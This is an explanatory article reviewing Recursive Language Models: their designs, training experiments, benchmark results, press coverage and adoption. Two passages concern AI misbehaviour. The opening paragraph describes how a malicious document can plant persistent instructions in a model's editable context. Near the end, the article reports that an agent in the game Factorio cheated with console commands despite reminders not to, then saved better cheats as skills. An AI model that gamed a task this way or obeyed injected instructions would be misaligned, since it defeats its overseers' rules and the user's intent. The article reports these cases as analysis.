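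An editable context also creates a security problem. If a malicious document causes the model to write an instruction into its own context, the instruction can remain after the document is gone. Shao and colleagues cite a case that OpenAI reported, in which a model put unauthorised instructions into its own summary and these affected its later behaviour.

### How much context deep recursion needs

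*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, replaces the Python session with two commands. The `call` command pauses the model and starts a copy that reads only the question it is given. The `return` command sends back the copy's answer and discards its reasoning. Copies can make further calls. Paused contexts are kept in storage, so only one context has to fit in the window at a time.

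An ordinary model that reasons for a million steps needs a context that can hold them all. The researchers prove that, with deep recursion, any computation of T steps can run in contexts that hold the input plus working text proportional to log T. A trillion steps therefore need only about twice as much working text as a million. They also prove that more elaborate scaffolds can't fundamentally improve on this.

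Recursion reduces the window size needed, but not the total work. The chain of paused contexts can become extremely long, and copies may solve the same subproblem repeatedly unless the system stores their answers. Recursion also doesn't shorten the input, so if a call has to read a million tokens, they still have to fit in the window. The researchers give finding a phrase in a long text as an example where recursion alone doesn't help. An RLM solves this problem by keeping the input in a variable, so that code can select the part a model reads.

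The researchers also ran experiments, because training may not find a suitable model even when a proof shows that one exists. In one experiment, they trained very small models to work out which player can force a win in Go on a 4×4 board. The models had to reproduce the whole search, and the training used the same search records in three formats.

| Format | Similar searches | Longer searches | Largest context in tokens |
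|---|---|---|---|
| One long text | 73.4% | 1.0% | 16,356 |
| One text with finished parts erased | 71.0% | 5.6% | 595 |
| Separate contexts with `call` and `return` | 91.8% | 38.5% | 54 |

This is good evidence for separate contexts because model size and the amount of training were the same. But the splits came from an exact solver, so the models never had to work out how to divide the problem.

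In the other experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles. It solved 98% of the easy ones, 95% of the medium ones and 64% of the hard ones, which were harder than any it had trained on. Guessing would score 50%. The much larger models in the comparison scored 46% to 53% on the hard puzzles, but they had no training on this task, so recursion alone doesn't explain the difference.

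### Control, tools and limits

| Design | What decides the splitting | What a sub-call can do | What is known before a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ-RLM | A formula, after the model picks a task type | Answer a prompt about a small piece | Depth, and upper limits on calls and cost |
| Recursive Agent Harness | The lead agent, in a script | Use files, commands and the web, and start subagents | Maximum depth |
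| Context Language Model | The model, as it works | Act as a subagent with its own editable context | Maximum context size |
| Formal recursive model | The model, with `call` | Reason in a new context and make further calls | In theory, the context needed for a given number of steps |

An estimate of what a run will cost is more useful than a budget, which a user can set on any of these systems. If checking 5,000 messages would cost $3, λ-RLM can calculate this before it starts, and the user can approve the run or choose a cheaper model. With no estimate, a lead agent on a $1 budget might run out of money after checking a third of the messages.

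That estimate requires a plan that can't change. If the first replies show that many complaints continue over several messages, a lead agent can rewrite its script to group messages by customer, but λ-RLM would keep counting the complaints piece by piece.

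## Training models for the loop, and using it for long reasoning

λ-RLM helps models that plan badly by giving them a ready-made plan. Another remedy is to train them to plan better. GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder learned about the loop only from a system prompt, which probably explains some of their stranger mistakes, such as returning a plan as the final answer.

### RLM-Qwen3-8B

Zhang and colleagues trained the first model to work as an RLM, RLM-Qwen3-8B, by having Qwen3-8B imitate Qwen3-Coder, which has 60 times as many parameters. Qwen3-8B had struggled as an RLM because it was weak at coding.

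The researchers collected three runs on each of 750 English tasks from LongBenchPro, a test of work with long documents, for a total of 2,250. Qwen3-Coder was the root model, and Qwen3-8B answered the sub-calls. They discarded every run that scored zero or ended after one turn. The remaining 1,072 included runs with partly correct answers.

The researchers then made each turn a separate training example. The input was the history up to that turn, and the target output was what Qwen3-Coder wrote next. They removed turns with more than about 100,000 characters of history because these wouldn't fit in Qwen3-8B's context window.

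In many of the remaining turns, Qwen3-Coder misused `FINAL` and `FINAL_VAR`, which would have taught the model being trained to do the same. If it wrote `FINAL(result)` when `result` was a variable, the user would receive the word "result" instead of the answer. Zhang and colleagues wrote a program to repair the common mistakes, and found that this made the trained model much better. Training took only 48 hours on a single H100 (an NVIDIA data-centre chip) or the equivalent.

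"Recursive Language Models" describes training Qwen3-8B only for the root role. A run may contain hundreds of sub-calls, but each is an ordinary request, such as reading a passage and answering a question about it, which Qwen3-8B could already handle. The model still had to learn how to explore a variable with code and when a sub-call is worth making.

As an RLM, the trained model beat the untrained one by a median of 28% on the four main tests. This is a relative gain, equivalent to a rise from 20 to 25.6 points. The trained model was also more than three times as fast, because it made better decisions and fewer mistakes. Zhang and colleagues say it approaches the performance of GPT-5 given the whole input on three tests, but that is an easy standard to approach, since GPT-5 scored almost nothing on two of the four.

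The gain carried over from LongBenchPro to different tasks, so the model learned something general about the loop. Part of what it learned may just have been how to end a run properly. Training another copy only on correctly formatted endings would show how much of the gain came from that.

### From 64,000 tokens to a million

A model trained by imitation also learns its teacher's bad plans. With reinforcement learning, it learns from its own attempts instead. Zhang and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on MRCRv2, a version of the MRCR test, which contains near-identical requests.

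The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model half the size of Qwen3-8B, on conversations of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens with two similar requests. Training lasted 150 steps, and the model made four attempts at each example, with up to 20 turns per attempt. Every 50 steps, the researchers tested it on conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens with eight similar requests, and it learned to handle these too.

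*The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis* (Zhang, Li and Khattab, 2026) reports that the score on the million-token version rose from nearly 0% to 100%. It describes the training inputs as 32,000 tokens with one target, so this may have been a different run. For comparison, Google reports 26.3% for its much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro at a million tokens.

The result is less surprising given how little reading the task requires. If `context` holds the conversation as a list of messages, two lines of code can find the reply to the fifth matching request:

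```python
places = [i for i, message in enumerate(context) if message == request]
answer = context[places[4] + 1]
```

The real data needs more careful handling, but a program like this works as well on a million tokens as on 60,000. The experiment is good evidence that a small model can learn a method that doesn't depend on length. It provides little evidence about tasks where a model has to understand every line.

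### Long reasoning on LongCoT-mini

Some problems are short to state but need a long chain of reasoning. LongCoT, a 2026 benchmark, builds such problems from smaller ones whose answers feed into each other. A model may solve each piece alone and still fail the whole problem. If it gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time, it gets all 20 right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), even if it never loses track of earlier results.

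An RLM could help with long reasoning by storing each result in a variable and giving each piece of the problem to a sub-call with a fresh context. Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of about 500 easier problems in five subjects. They also tried adding hints on how to split up the problems.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with hints | GPT-5.2 as an RLM | GPT-5.2 as an RLM with hints |
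|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 37.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 27.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 32.0 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 19.1 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 30.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Overall | 38.7 | 28.6 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

Without hints, the RLM raised the overall score by 12 points but did far worse in mathematics and computer science. Zhang and Khattab, in *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, read the runs to find out why. In most cases, GPT-5.2 had written brute-force code that ran until it timed out and crashed the session. Sometimes it split the problem and delegated the pieces, but it rarely checked whether the replies were right.

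The same weakness appeared with another model and other software. Raymond Weitekamp had raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall score from 13.0 to 45.4 by running it with DSPy's RLM, but the model scored only 6.3 in mathematics and 4.0 in computer science.

Zhang and Khattab then had Claude Code examine the failed runs overnight and write the hints. According to these, GPT-5.2 should first use a sub-call to list the smaller problems and which answers each one needs. If problems B and C both need the answer to A, and D needs the answers to B and C, the root model should send A, then B and C together, then D, copying the earlier answers into each new request. It should check every answer before using it, for example by rephrasing the question and sending it again.

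The hints raised the score in every subject, most in computer science. However, Claude Code wrote them after looking at runs on the same benchmark, and they describe how LongCoT problems are built, though they don't contain answers. GPT-5.2 would therefore probably score below 65.6 on new problems of other kinds.

For GPT-5.2 without the loop, similar hints lowered the overall score to 28.6, though Zhang and Khattab say they spent more effort on these hints than on the RLM's. They conclude that a model can know the right way to split a problem and still fail to carry it out in one long chain of thought. In mathematics, however, the hints raised GPT-5.2's score without the loop to 37.0, 5 points above the RLM with hints. With roughly 100 problems per subject, that difference could be luck, but it is no evidence that the loop helps in mathematics once the model has a plan.

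### How much of the gain is Python?

Unlike GPT-5.2 without the loop, the RLM could run code. A program that searches through chess moves or combinations of true and false statements may solve a problem without the model having to split it cleverly. Zhang and Khattab acknowledge that such programs inflate the chess and logic scores.

Chess and logic account for 80% of the RLM's total gain with hints. It gained 62.4 points in chess and 45.4 in logic, compared with 15.0 in chemistry, 6.0 in mathematics and 5.6 in computer science. Without hints, the average over the other three subjects fell from 34.5 to 22.2.

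The hints complicate this explanation because they forbid solver code. GPT-5.2 was supposed to leave all the reasoning to sub-calls and use Python only to store, pass on and check answers. If it followed the hints, the 99% in chess and logic is strong evidence that splitting problems up helps. Counting the runs that contained solver code would show whether it did. Running GPT-5.2 with Python but no sub-calls would also help, since that comparison separated the effects of Python and sub-calls on long inputs.

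LongCoT also tested RLMs and usually found them worse than the model alone. It concluded that RLMs suit problems that are sequential or need retrieval, and that tracking a web of dependencies is much harder for them. Zhang and Khattab object that code can describe a web of dependencies as easily as a list. Their runs with hints support the view that the RLM design can handle such problems, but their runs without hints suggest that LongCoT was right about how models not trained to use it perform.

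### The "mismanaged geniuses" hypothesis

Zhang and Khattab present LongCoT-mini as an example of a broader idea, the mismanaged geniuses hypothesis, which they had published with Zhening Li in April 2026. They argue that the best current models perform far below their ability because the systems around them use individual calls badly. Most agents follow a division of labour that a person designed for one kind of task. Zhang, Li and Khattab expect the next big improvement to come from models that learn to divide up and manage their own work, rather than from larger models.

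Their reasoning starts from the fact that models do better on inputs like those they were trained on ("in-distribution") than on unfamiliar ones. A task with 500 steps may be unfamiliar even if every step is routine. If a model splits the task into single steps, each call gets a familiar input. Splitting the task also has to be familiar to the root model, or that becomes the difficult step.

Researchers therefore have to build a scaffold in which a model can express useful ways of splitting a task, such as a `for` loop that splits it into thousands of parts, and then train the model to choose well among them. Zhang, Li and Khattab believe that models already have most of the abilities this requires, and cite the MRCRv2 experiment as an example.

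The LongCoT-mini results partly support the hypothesis, since the same model in the same loop scored 15 points higher with better instructions. But even with those instructions, the RLM failed two thirds of the mathematics problems. A defender could reply that the management was still poor, but the same could be said of almost any failure, so the hypothesis is hard to refute. A stricter test would give the model the correct split for problems whose pieces it reliably solves. If it still failed the whole problem, bad splitting couldn't be the reason.

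The hypothesis also holds that teaching models to combine calls is cheaper than scaling them up. Testing this would mean spending the same budget on each approach and comparing the results.

### Familiar calls in unfamiliar tasks

Zhang and Khattab developed the idea in a blog post in July 2026. According to the newsletter article *RLM Code*, they argued that generalization can come from the harness, or scaffold, as well as from training larger models on more tasks. In November, they and Souradip Chakraborty published experiments. They call the property they want "locally in-distribution", meaning that each call receives an input the model can handle, even if the task as a whole is new.

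Two things have to carry over from training to a new task. The root model has to write similar code, and that code has to work as well as before. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab express this as a lower limit on the score for new tasks:

new score ≥ R − e − R·h − l

R is the highest possible score and e is how far the system falls short of it in training. The term h measures how much the root model's choice of code changes, from 0 for no change to 1 for completely different code. The last term, l, is the average change in score when the same code runs on the new task. If R = 1, e = 0.10, h = 0.05 and l = 0.10, the new score is at least 0.75.

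The formula explains little because it doesn't specify when h and l will be small. The word "familiar" has a similar problem. The researchers judge whether a sub-call is familiar by checking whether the model answers it reliably, rather than whether it resembles the model's training data. On that definition, the claim is close to saying that a system succeeds when all of its parts do, so the experiments matter more than the theory.

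### Training on short tasks, testing on long ones

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. They did this in three setups, in which the model read the whole input, used Python without sub-calls, or ran as an RLM. In the RLM, they again trained only the root role. The scores below, out of 100, are for the long versions before and after training on all six short tasks together.

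| Task | Training length | Test length | Whole input | Python, no sub-calls | RLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCRv2 | 32K–64K | 2M–4M | 0 → 1 | 0 → 56 | 2 → 88 |
| GraphWalks | up to 128K | 256K–1M | 8 → 8 | 14 → 84 | 30 → 98 |
| LongBenchPro | 32K | 256K | 30 → 37 | 11 → 28 | 26 → 40 |
| OOLONG | 32K | 256K | 32 → 32 | 14 → 0 | 32 → 60 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 8K | 32K | 24 → 28 | 10 → 34 | 18 → 75 |
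| Ada-LEval | 8K | 128K | 28 → 36 | 16 → 32 | 24 → 46 |

MRCRv2 inputs are many times longer than the whole-input model's context window, so it had little chance on that benchmark. On OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs the inputs fit, and the RLM still improved far more than the whole-input model. These are the most convincing results in the table, although the OOLONG-Pairs test reused the 20 training queries with longer data. On LongBenchPro, the RLM's 3-point lead after training is too small to mean much.

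Python alone accounts for most of the improvement on MRCRv2 and GraphWalks, where a short program can find the answer. OOLONG requires judgements about meaning, and there the RLM needed its sub-calls. In one training run it split 787 questions into batches of 20, had a model label each batch, and counted the labels. On a test with 6,374 questions it wrote the same program, which made 321 sub-calls instead of 41. Each sub-call still received about 20 questions, so no single call was harder.

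The fall to 0 without sub-calls probably exaggerates their value. In that version the researchers also removed the limit on printed output, so the model could print the whole input and read it. That may work at 32,000 tokens but not at 256,000. A version that removed only the sub-calls would be a better comparison.

They also tested Pi, a coding agent that has subagents and gets its input in a file. In one pair of OOLONG runs, its steps on the short training task and the long test task were 92% similar by a count of shared words, but it scored full marks on the short task and zero on the long one. Pi had often learned habits that suit only short inputs, such as reading a fixed part of the data, so writing similar code on a new task is not enough to solve it. It would count against the hypothesis if RLMs often failed in this way too, or if models that read the whole input improved just as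 much after the same training.

### New subjects and harder tests

Training also helped with new subjects and new kinds of task. The RLM trained on the six short tasks had learned to sort trivia questions, and its score for sorting messages into spam and non-spam rose from 36 to 56. Its score for finding mathematics problems that share a technique, a kind of task not in its training, rose from 12 to 30. When the model was given the whole input instead, training raised its scores on these tests by only 4 points and 1 point.

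Learning to use the loop on one set of tasks evidently doesn't prepare a model for all others. An RLM trained only on GraphWalks went from 30 to 96 on that task but stayed at 32 on OOLONG. On eight harder benchmarks, including CorpusQA and the full BrowseComp-Plus, training on the six short tasks raised Qwen3-30B's average from 15.3 to 22.3, slightly below the 22.6 it scored untrained with the whole input. The newer Qwen3.8-27B rose only from 46.1 to 48.5 as an RLM. Training Qwen3-30B on a much broader mixture of tasks worked only slightly better than training it on the six.

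The researchers responded by building practice tasks for each of the eight benchmarks. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 separate examples of each benchmark and some of Qwen3.8-27B's runs. Claude worked out a program that could solve the task, then invented new tasks that the same program could solve. For OOLONG-Real, which asks about dice rolls in real Dungeons & Dragons sessions, it generated sessions with an invented cast. Training Qwen3.8-27B on about 8,000 successful runs on such tasks produced RLM-27B.

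For three benchmarks, a program supplied the replies to sub-calls, including some deliberate errors. This works because only the root model's behaviour is being trained, and it saves time. RLM-27B averaged 50 seconds per run on the invented version of OBLIQ-Bench and 229 seconds on the real one.

RLM-27B averaged 58.5 on the eight benchmarks, 12.4 points higher than the untrained model in the same loop. It made at least one sub-call in 97% of runs, up from 43%, and needed 6.5 turns, down from 18.4. Only 1% of its runs reached the 40-turn limit, compared with a third of the untrained model's runs. This is strong evidence that training can fix many of the wasteful behaviors of untrained root models.

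RLM-27B's gains on these tests are weaker evidence of generalization, because the practice tasks were designed around the tests. The researchers checked whether test questions shared any 13-word sequence with a practice task. No questions did in BrowseComp-Plus, LongReason and OBLIQ-Bench, where RLM-27B gained an average of 2.2 points. In the other five tests, many or all of the questions did, and the average gain was 18.5 points.

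The shared wording is in the instructions and question templates. The documents and answers were different, so RLM-27B can't have memorised the answers. LongReason also had little room for improvement, since the untrained model already scored 85.3. Still, the largest gains came on tests whose questions closely resembled the practice tasks. Leaving one of the eight benchmarks out of the practice tasks and then testing on it would show how much the model had learned about splitting up work in general.

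## How the press, researchers and developers received it

On 1 January 2026, the day after the paper appeared, Prime Intellect called RLMs "the paradigm of 2026" in a blog post. The company predicted that training models to manage their own context would be the next major breakthrough, leading to agents that work for weeks or months. Prime Intellect sells software and computing power for training models, so it stood to benefit. Asif Razzaq covered the paper and the company's version of the method in an article the next day, and larger technology sites followed.

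### What the headlines claimed

On 20 January, VentureBeat published Ben Dickson's *MIT's new 'recursive' framework lets LLMs process 10 million tokens without context rot* (2026). eWeek ran the boldest headline, *MIT Just Solved AI's Memory Problem (And It's Brilliantly Simple)*. The Batch, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, chose a calmer title, *Context As An External Variable*, and reported mostly benchmark scores. The big claims were still circulating in spring. On 23 April, an AI-generated article on gentic.news, *MIT's RLM Handles 10M+ Tokens, Outperforms RAG on Long-Context Benchmarks* (2026), repeated the 10-million-token figure and added that the method outperformed retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

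The 10-million-token figure comes from one test, BrowseComp-Plus. The next longest inputs, in CodeQA, reached 4.2 million tokens. In the stew festival run, GPT-5 sent only one of the 1,000 documents to another model, so "process" overstates what happened to the other 999. The figure has held up well, as Qwen3.8-27B later answered most questions about the far larger full collection, though this is still the same kind of search.

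Gentic.news conflated two results in its summary, reporting that the RLM handled more than 10 million tokens and scored 58.0. That score comes from OOLONG-Pairs, where the inputs are about 32,000 tokens long.

VentureBeat's headline claim, "without context rot", is wrong, because Zhang and colleagues found that the RLM's accuracy also falls with length, only more slowly. The Batch puts its OOLONG-Pairs score at about 50% with a million tokens, compared with 58% at 32,000. That is a small drop for an input 32 times as long, so the wording in VentureBeat's article, that performance "holds steady", is closer to the truth. According to the developer and writer Drew Breunig, in *Handling Your Long Context Today & Designing Your Agent Tomorrow*, Zhang's original blog post had already made the stronger claim, reporting no decline even above 10 million tokens.

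Zhang's best-known recognition is a profile in the July 2026 issue of Scientific American, part of a series on young American scientists. The profile, *Alex L. Zhang*, first describes RLMs as solving context rot and then as working around it. The second description is right, because the models still read long inputs as badly as before and the loop gives them shorter inputs.

Some smaller errors also made the method look better than the results showed. VentureBeat reported that the RLM was up to three times cheaper than summarising on BrowseComp-Plus. In the May 2026 results, the RLM was cheaper with Qwen3-Coder but more expensive with GPT-5. The Batch compared the RLM's 58% with GPT-5 on OOLONG-Pairs with about 0.3% for retrieval and summarising agents, but those agents were using Qwen3-Coder. The retrieval agent scored 24.7% with GPT-5.

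In his VentureBeat interview, Zhang said RLMs work alongside retrieval rather than replacing it, and warned that users would probably have to build their own guardrails.

### "Isn't this just subagents?"

Some programmers were less impressed. When the paper reached the discussion site Hacker News in January, the user Legend2440 asked, "Isn't this just subagents?" and called the idea neat but not new. Another user, bob1029, thought it was retrieval in which the model, rather than a person, writes the search method. That description fits the stew festival run well but not OOLONG, where the code may send every line to a sub-call.

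Others objected to the name. A user called johnnyfived asked how anyone could call a system with a depth of 1 recursive. In the RLM repository's README, Zhang and colleagues answer that the whole system is a language model, because it turns text into text, and that it relies on calls to language models. This is a loose use of "recursive". The complaint was fair in January but is weaker now that the paper goes to depth 3.

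Another commenter answered by quoting Zhang and Khattab's 2025 blog post, in which they argued that most agents split up a task, whereas an RLM splits up the context and lets the model choose how. They named ROMA, an agent that divides a problem among subagents, as the closest existing system. A user called nostrebored replied that managing context was one of the only reasons competent people used subagents. The distinction has since become harder to defend, because Zhang and Khattab's own LongCoT experiments used an RLM to split up tasks with short inputs.

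The paper's comparison with Algorithm 2 gives a better answer. In an RLM, the prompt is a variable and code starts the calls to the model, and anyone can check whether another system has these features.

Some critics see little invention in RLMs. In *RLM Implementations vs llm-do*, zby points out that agent frameworks such as PydanticAI have long let a tool call another agent, and that an RLM combines known ingredients in the right proportions. In *RLM (Recursive Language Model)*, zby adds that the method solves a problem that agents with access to files don't have, and that any programmer would leave the data on disk and read it in pieces. OpenCode nearly tied with the RLM when both used GPT-5, which mostly supports this view.

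### Earlier systems

In 2021, four years before RLMs, OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole books recursively. A program cut each book into sections, and the model summarised each section, then summarised the summaries until only one was left. This worked on books far longer than the model's context window. But the researchers had fixed the procedure in advance, and it could only produce summaries.

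ViperGPT (2023) answered questions about images by having a model write a Python program that called vision models. The image stayed in a variable that the program handled. This is close to the RLM's central idea. But the model wrote the whole program at once, so it couldn't look at a result and change its plan. Zhang and colleagues make the same objection to DisCIPL (2025), a system whose programs call language models.

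THREAD and ReDel, both from 2024, let the model decide during a task when to hand part of it to another copy of itself. As with other delegating agents, they were limited because the model had to write out each request and the input had to fit in its context window.

The closest predecessor is REPL-Plan, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models*, designed for tasks such as shopping on a website. A model writes code line by line in a session and sees the results as it goes. It can also call functions that don't exist yet. A simplified version of one of their examples looks like this:

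```python
for item in items:
    if item_matches(item, description):
        matching.append(item)
```

The function `item_matches` is undefined. When the loop first calls it, the system opens a child session and passes the two arguments to that session. A model there decides whether the product fits the description and returns an answer, and the loop continues. The child session can also open its own child sessions. If the loop calls `item_matches` again, the same child session resumes with its earlier work still available, which helps it give consistent answers.

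REPL-Plan, by Liu and colleagues, used what Zhang and colleagues call symbolic recursion about a year before Zhang and colleagues' blog post. Liu and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o-mini on real shopping sites, where a page could have 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. On the harder tasks, such as adding every suitable printer to the cart, REPL-Plan reached 39.6% of an expert's score. An ordinary agent reached 17.6% and THREAD scored zero, though they had to modify THREAD to run it.

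REPL-Plan let code process a web page as a string, but it also printed the page in the main and child sessions, so the input still entered the context window. Liu and colleagues also gave the model expert demonstrations and didn't test inputs of millions of tokens.

| System | What decides the splitting | Can a loop in code start model calls? | Can the input exceed the window? |
|---|---|---|---|
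| Book summarising (2021) | A fixed procedure | Yes | Yes |
| ViperGPT (2023) | A model, in one program | Yes | Images only |
| THREAD (2024) | A model, as it works | No | No |
| ReDel (2024) | A model, as it works | No | No |
| REPL-Plan (2024) | A model, as it works | Yes | No, because it prints the input |
| RLM (2025) | A model, as it works | Yes | Yes |

None of the earlier systems combines all three features, so Zhang and colleagues can reasonably claim the combination as new, though this is a narrower claim than the headlines suggested. REPL-Plan with a strict limit on printed output would closely resemble an RLM, and the May 2026 paper doesn't cite it.

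### Who has built on it

SourcePulse, a site that tracks open-source projects, counted 2,717 GitHub stars for Zhang and colleagues' code about two months after they created the repository. Stars show interest but are weak evidence of use, since adding one takes a single click. The same page lists 33 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) in 30 days. These are better evidence of use, because people seldom improve software they haven't tried.

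The README lists nine projects under the heading "RLMs in the Wild", including the frameworks DSPy and Ax, a command-line tool, a guide from the sandbox company Daytona, and a post by the AI company Symbolica about its results on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2. The list shows that developers have built on the idea, but it doesn't identify any company that runs an RLM for its customers.

DSPy's support isn't independent evidence either, because Khattab co-authored both DSPy and the RLM paper, as noted in *rlm-harness*, a package built on DSPy. DSPy still marks its RLM as experimental and warns that the interface may change. Trampoline AI advertises *predict-rlm*, which extends DSPy's RLM, as "production-grade", but this describes the developers' aim and doesn't show that anyone uses it in production.

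LangChain, a company that makes popular tools for building agents, has no such tie to MIT. In July, Runkle (2026) announced LangChain's support for the method in *How to Use RLMs in Deep Agents*. Runkle admits that this version differs from the original, since it sends sub-calls to full agents with their own tools and doesn't require the whole prompt to go into a variable. Runkle suggests that "recursive agents" might be a more precise name. Runkle also repeats a claim that Zhang and colleagues had withdrawn in May, that RLMs handle inputs a hundred times the size of the context window.

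LangChain ran a small test with OOLONG-style questions about thousands of news headlines. On 19 questions with 128,000 tokens of input, its agent scored 0.44 without the code session, often giving up, and 0.79 with it. On 21 questions at 64,000 tokens, the scores were closer, at 0.58 and 0.67. The agent was slower with the code session at both lengths and, at 128,000 tokens, cost more despite using fewer tokens. The test was only a proof of concept, but the result at the longer length is encouraging because LangChain hadn't tuned the agent for the task.

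Prime Intellect has invested the most in RLMs. In an announcement with Intel Capital, it wrote that it had been scaling up RLM training for months. In August 2026 it released an open-source coding agent, described in *Prime Agent*, which Zhang co-wrote. The agent's only tool is a Python session, from which it can start other agents. These agents send their findings back as messages, so a loop can't simply add up their answers as it can with `llm_query`.

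Prime Intellect compared it with other coding agents on nine tests, with the main input in a file. These are four of them, with scores out of 100:

| Test | Opus 5, Prime Agent | Opus 5, Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Sol, Prime Agent | GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOLONG | 90.0 | 92.0 | 94.0 | 50.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 92.9 | 92.2 | 91.1 | 89.5 |
| LongBench-v2 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 71.4 | 70.4 |
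| LongCoT-mini | 72.2 | 55.8 | 67.1 | 68.1 |

With each of these models, Prime Agent won six of the nine tests, mostly by small margins. The original RLM, with GPT-5, beat OpenCode decisively only on OOLONG-Pairs. Claude Code and Codex now score about 90 on that test, almost the same as Prime Agent. Better models probably explain part of the change. Claude Code can also start subagents from a script now, but it is unclear whether it did so in these runs.

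Prime Intellect also describes a failure that supports Zhang's warning about guardrails. While playing the factory-building game Factorio, Prime Agent found that it could use console commands to put resources directly into its machines, and it did so despite a regular reminder not to cheat. It then began saving more efficient ways of cheating through a feature that lets it save useful skills.

The clearest account of company use comes from the software firm Etiya. In *Running Recursive Language Models in production*, berkkirik describes spending a few weeks there connecting the RLM package to OpenCode. The connection took extra work, although VentureBeat had called RLMs a "drop-in replacement" for ordinary model calls. A coding agent like OpenCode needs the model to reply with requests for its tools, such as editing a file, while an RLM tends to do everything in its own Python session. The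 developers eventually added a setting to switch between modes.

Claude Code's dynamic workflows could be the most widely used system related to the RLM, if they count as one. hjaveed, in *Claude Code Dynamic Workflows*, notes that their basic design already appeared in the MIT work, and shashikant86, in *Dynamic Workflows Vs Recursive Language Models (RLMs)*, reports a continuing debate over whether they apply RLM principles. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* gives a similar reason for them, which is that planning and doing a long task in one context window can break down. The resemblance doesn't show that Anthropic got the idea from MIT, since subagents and scripts were already common and REPL-Plan had combined something like them in 2024.

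### Praise and complaints from people who tried it

Breunig's February account is one of the most useful because he describes what he ran. He gave RLMs log files of more than 400 megabytes without trouble. In another test, he used DSPy to run Kimi K2 on a collection of image-generation prompts too large for any model's context window, and asked which celebrities appeared most often. The model sampled the data, tested a method, applied it to the rest and gave the right answer within its limit of five turns.

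It also took more than a dozen calls and several minutes, even on a fast service. Qwen3-30B lost track of its progress and ran out of turns. Breunig advises against using RLMs on small inputs, because the user has to wait while the model explores text that could have gone straight into the prompt. He also notes that an RLM doesn't protect against false information in the input. He has seen teams use RLMs on large codebases and datasets, but doesn't name the teams.

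The most enthusiastic supporters compare RLMs with reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering. Raymond Weitekamp, who ran the early LongCoT tests with Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave a talk for AI Engineer called "RLMs are the new reasoning models". An essay with the same title argues that RLMs merge reasoning and tool use, because the model treats its own prompt as something to compute with. Breunig more modestly compares RLMs with step-by-step prompting, which also began as a simple trick and became much more powerful once companies trained models to reason that way. RLM-27B's gains give this comparison some support, though so far mostly on tasks that resemble its training.

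Supporters also cite the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise. Stanford's slides raise the question of why engineers should design elaborate scaffolds when they could train the model to manage its own input and calls. For now the answer depends on the model, since λ-RLM's hand-written plans helped weak models much more than strong ones.

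Breunig was most excited about a use that combines the two approaches. An RLM run several times on the same job tends to settle into similar steps. A developer can read the records of those runs, pick out the steps that work, and build them into an ordinary agent that is faster and more reliable. For the 5,000 customer messages, a developer might have an RLM find a good batch size and question once, then run the same short script every week.
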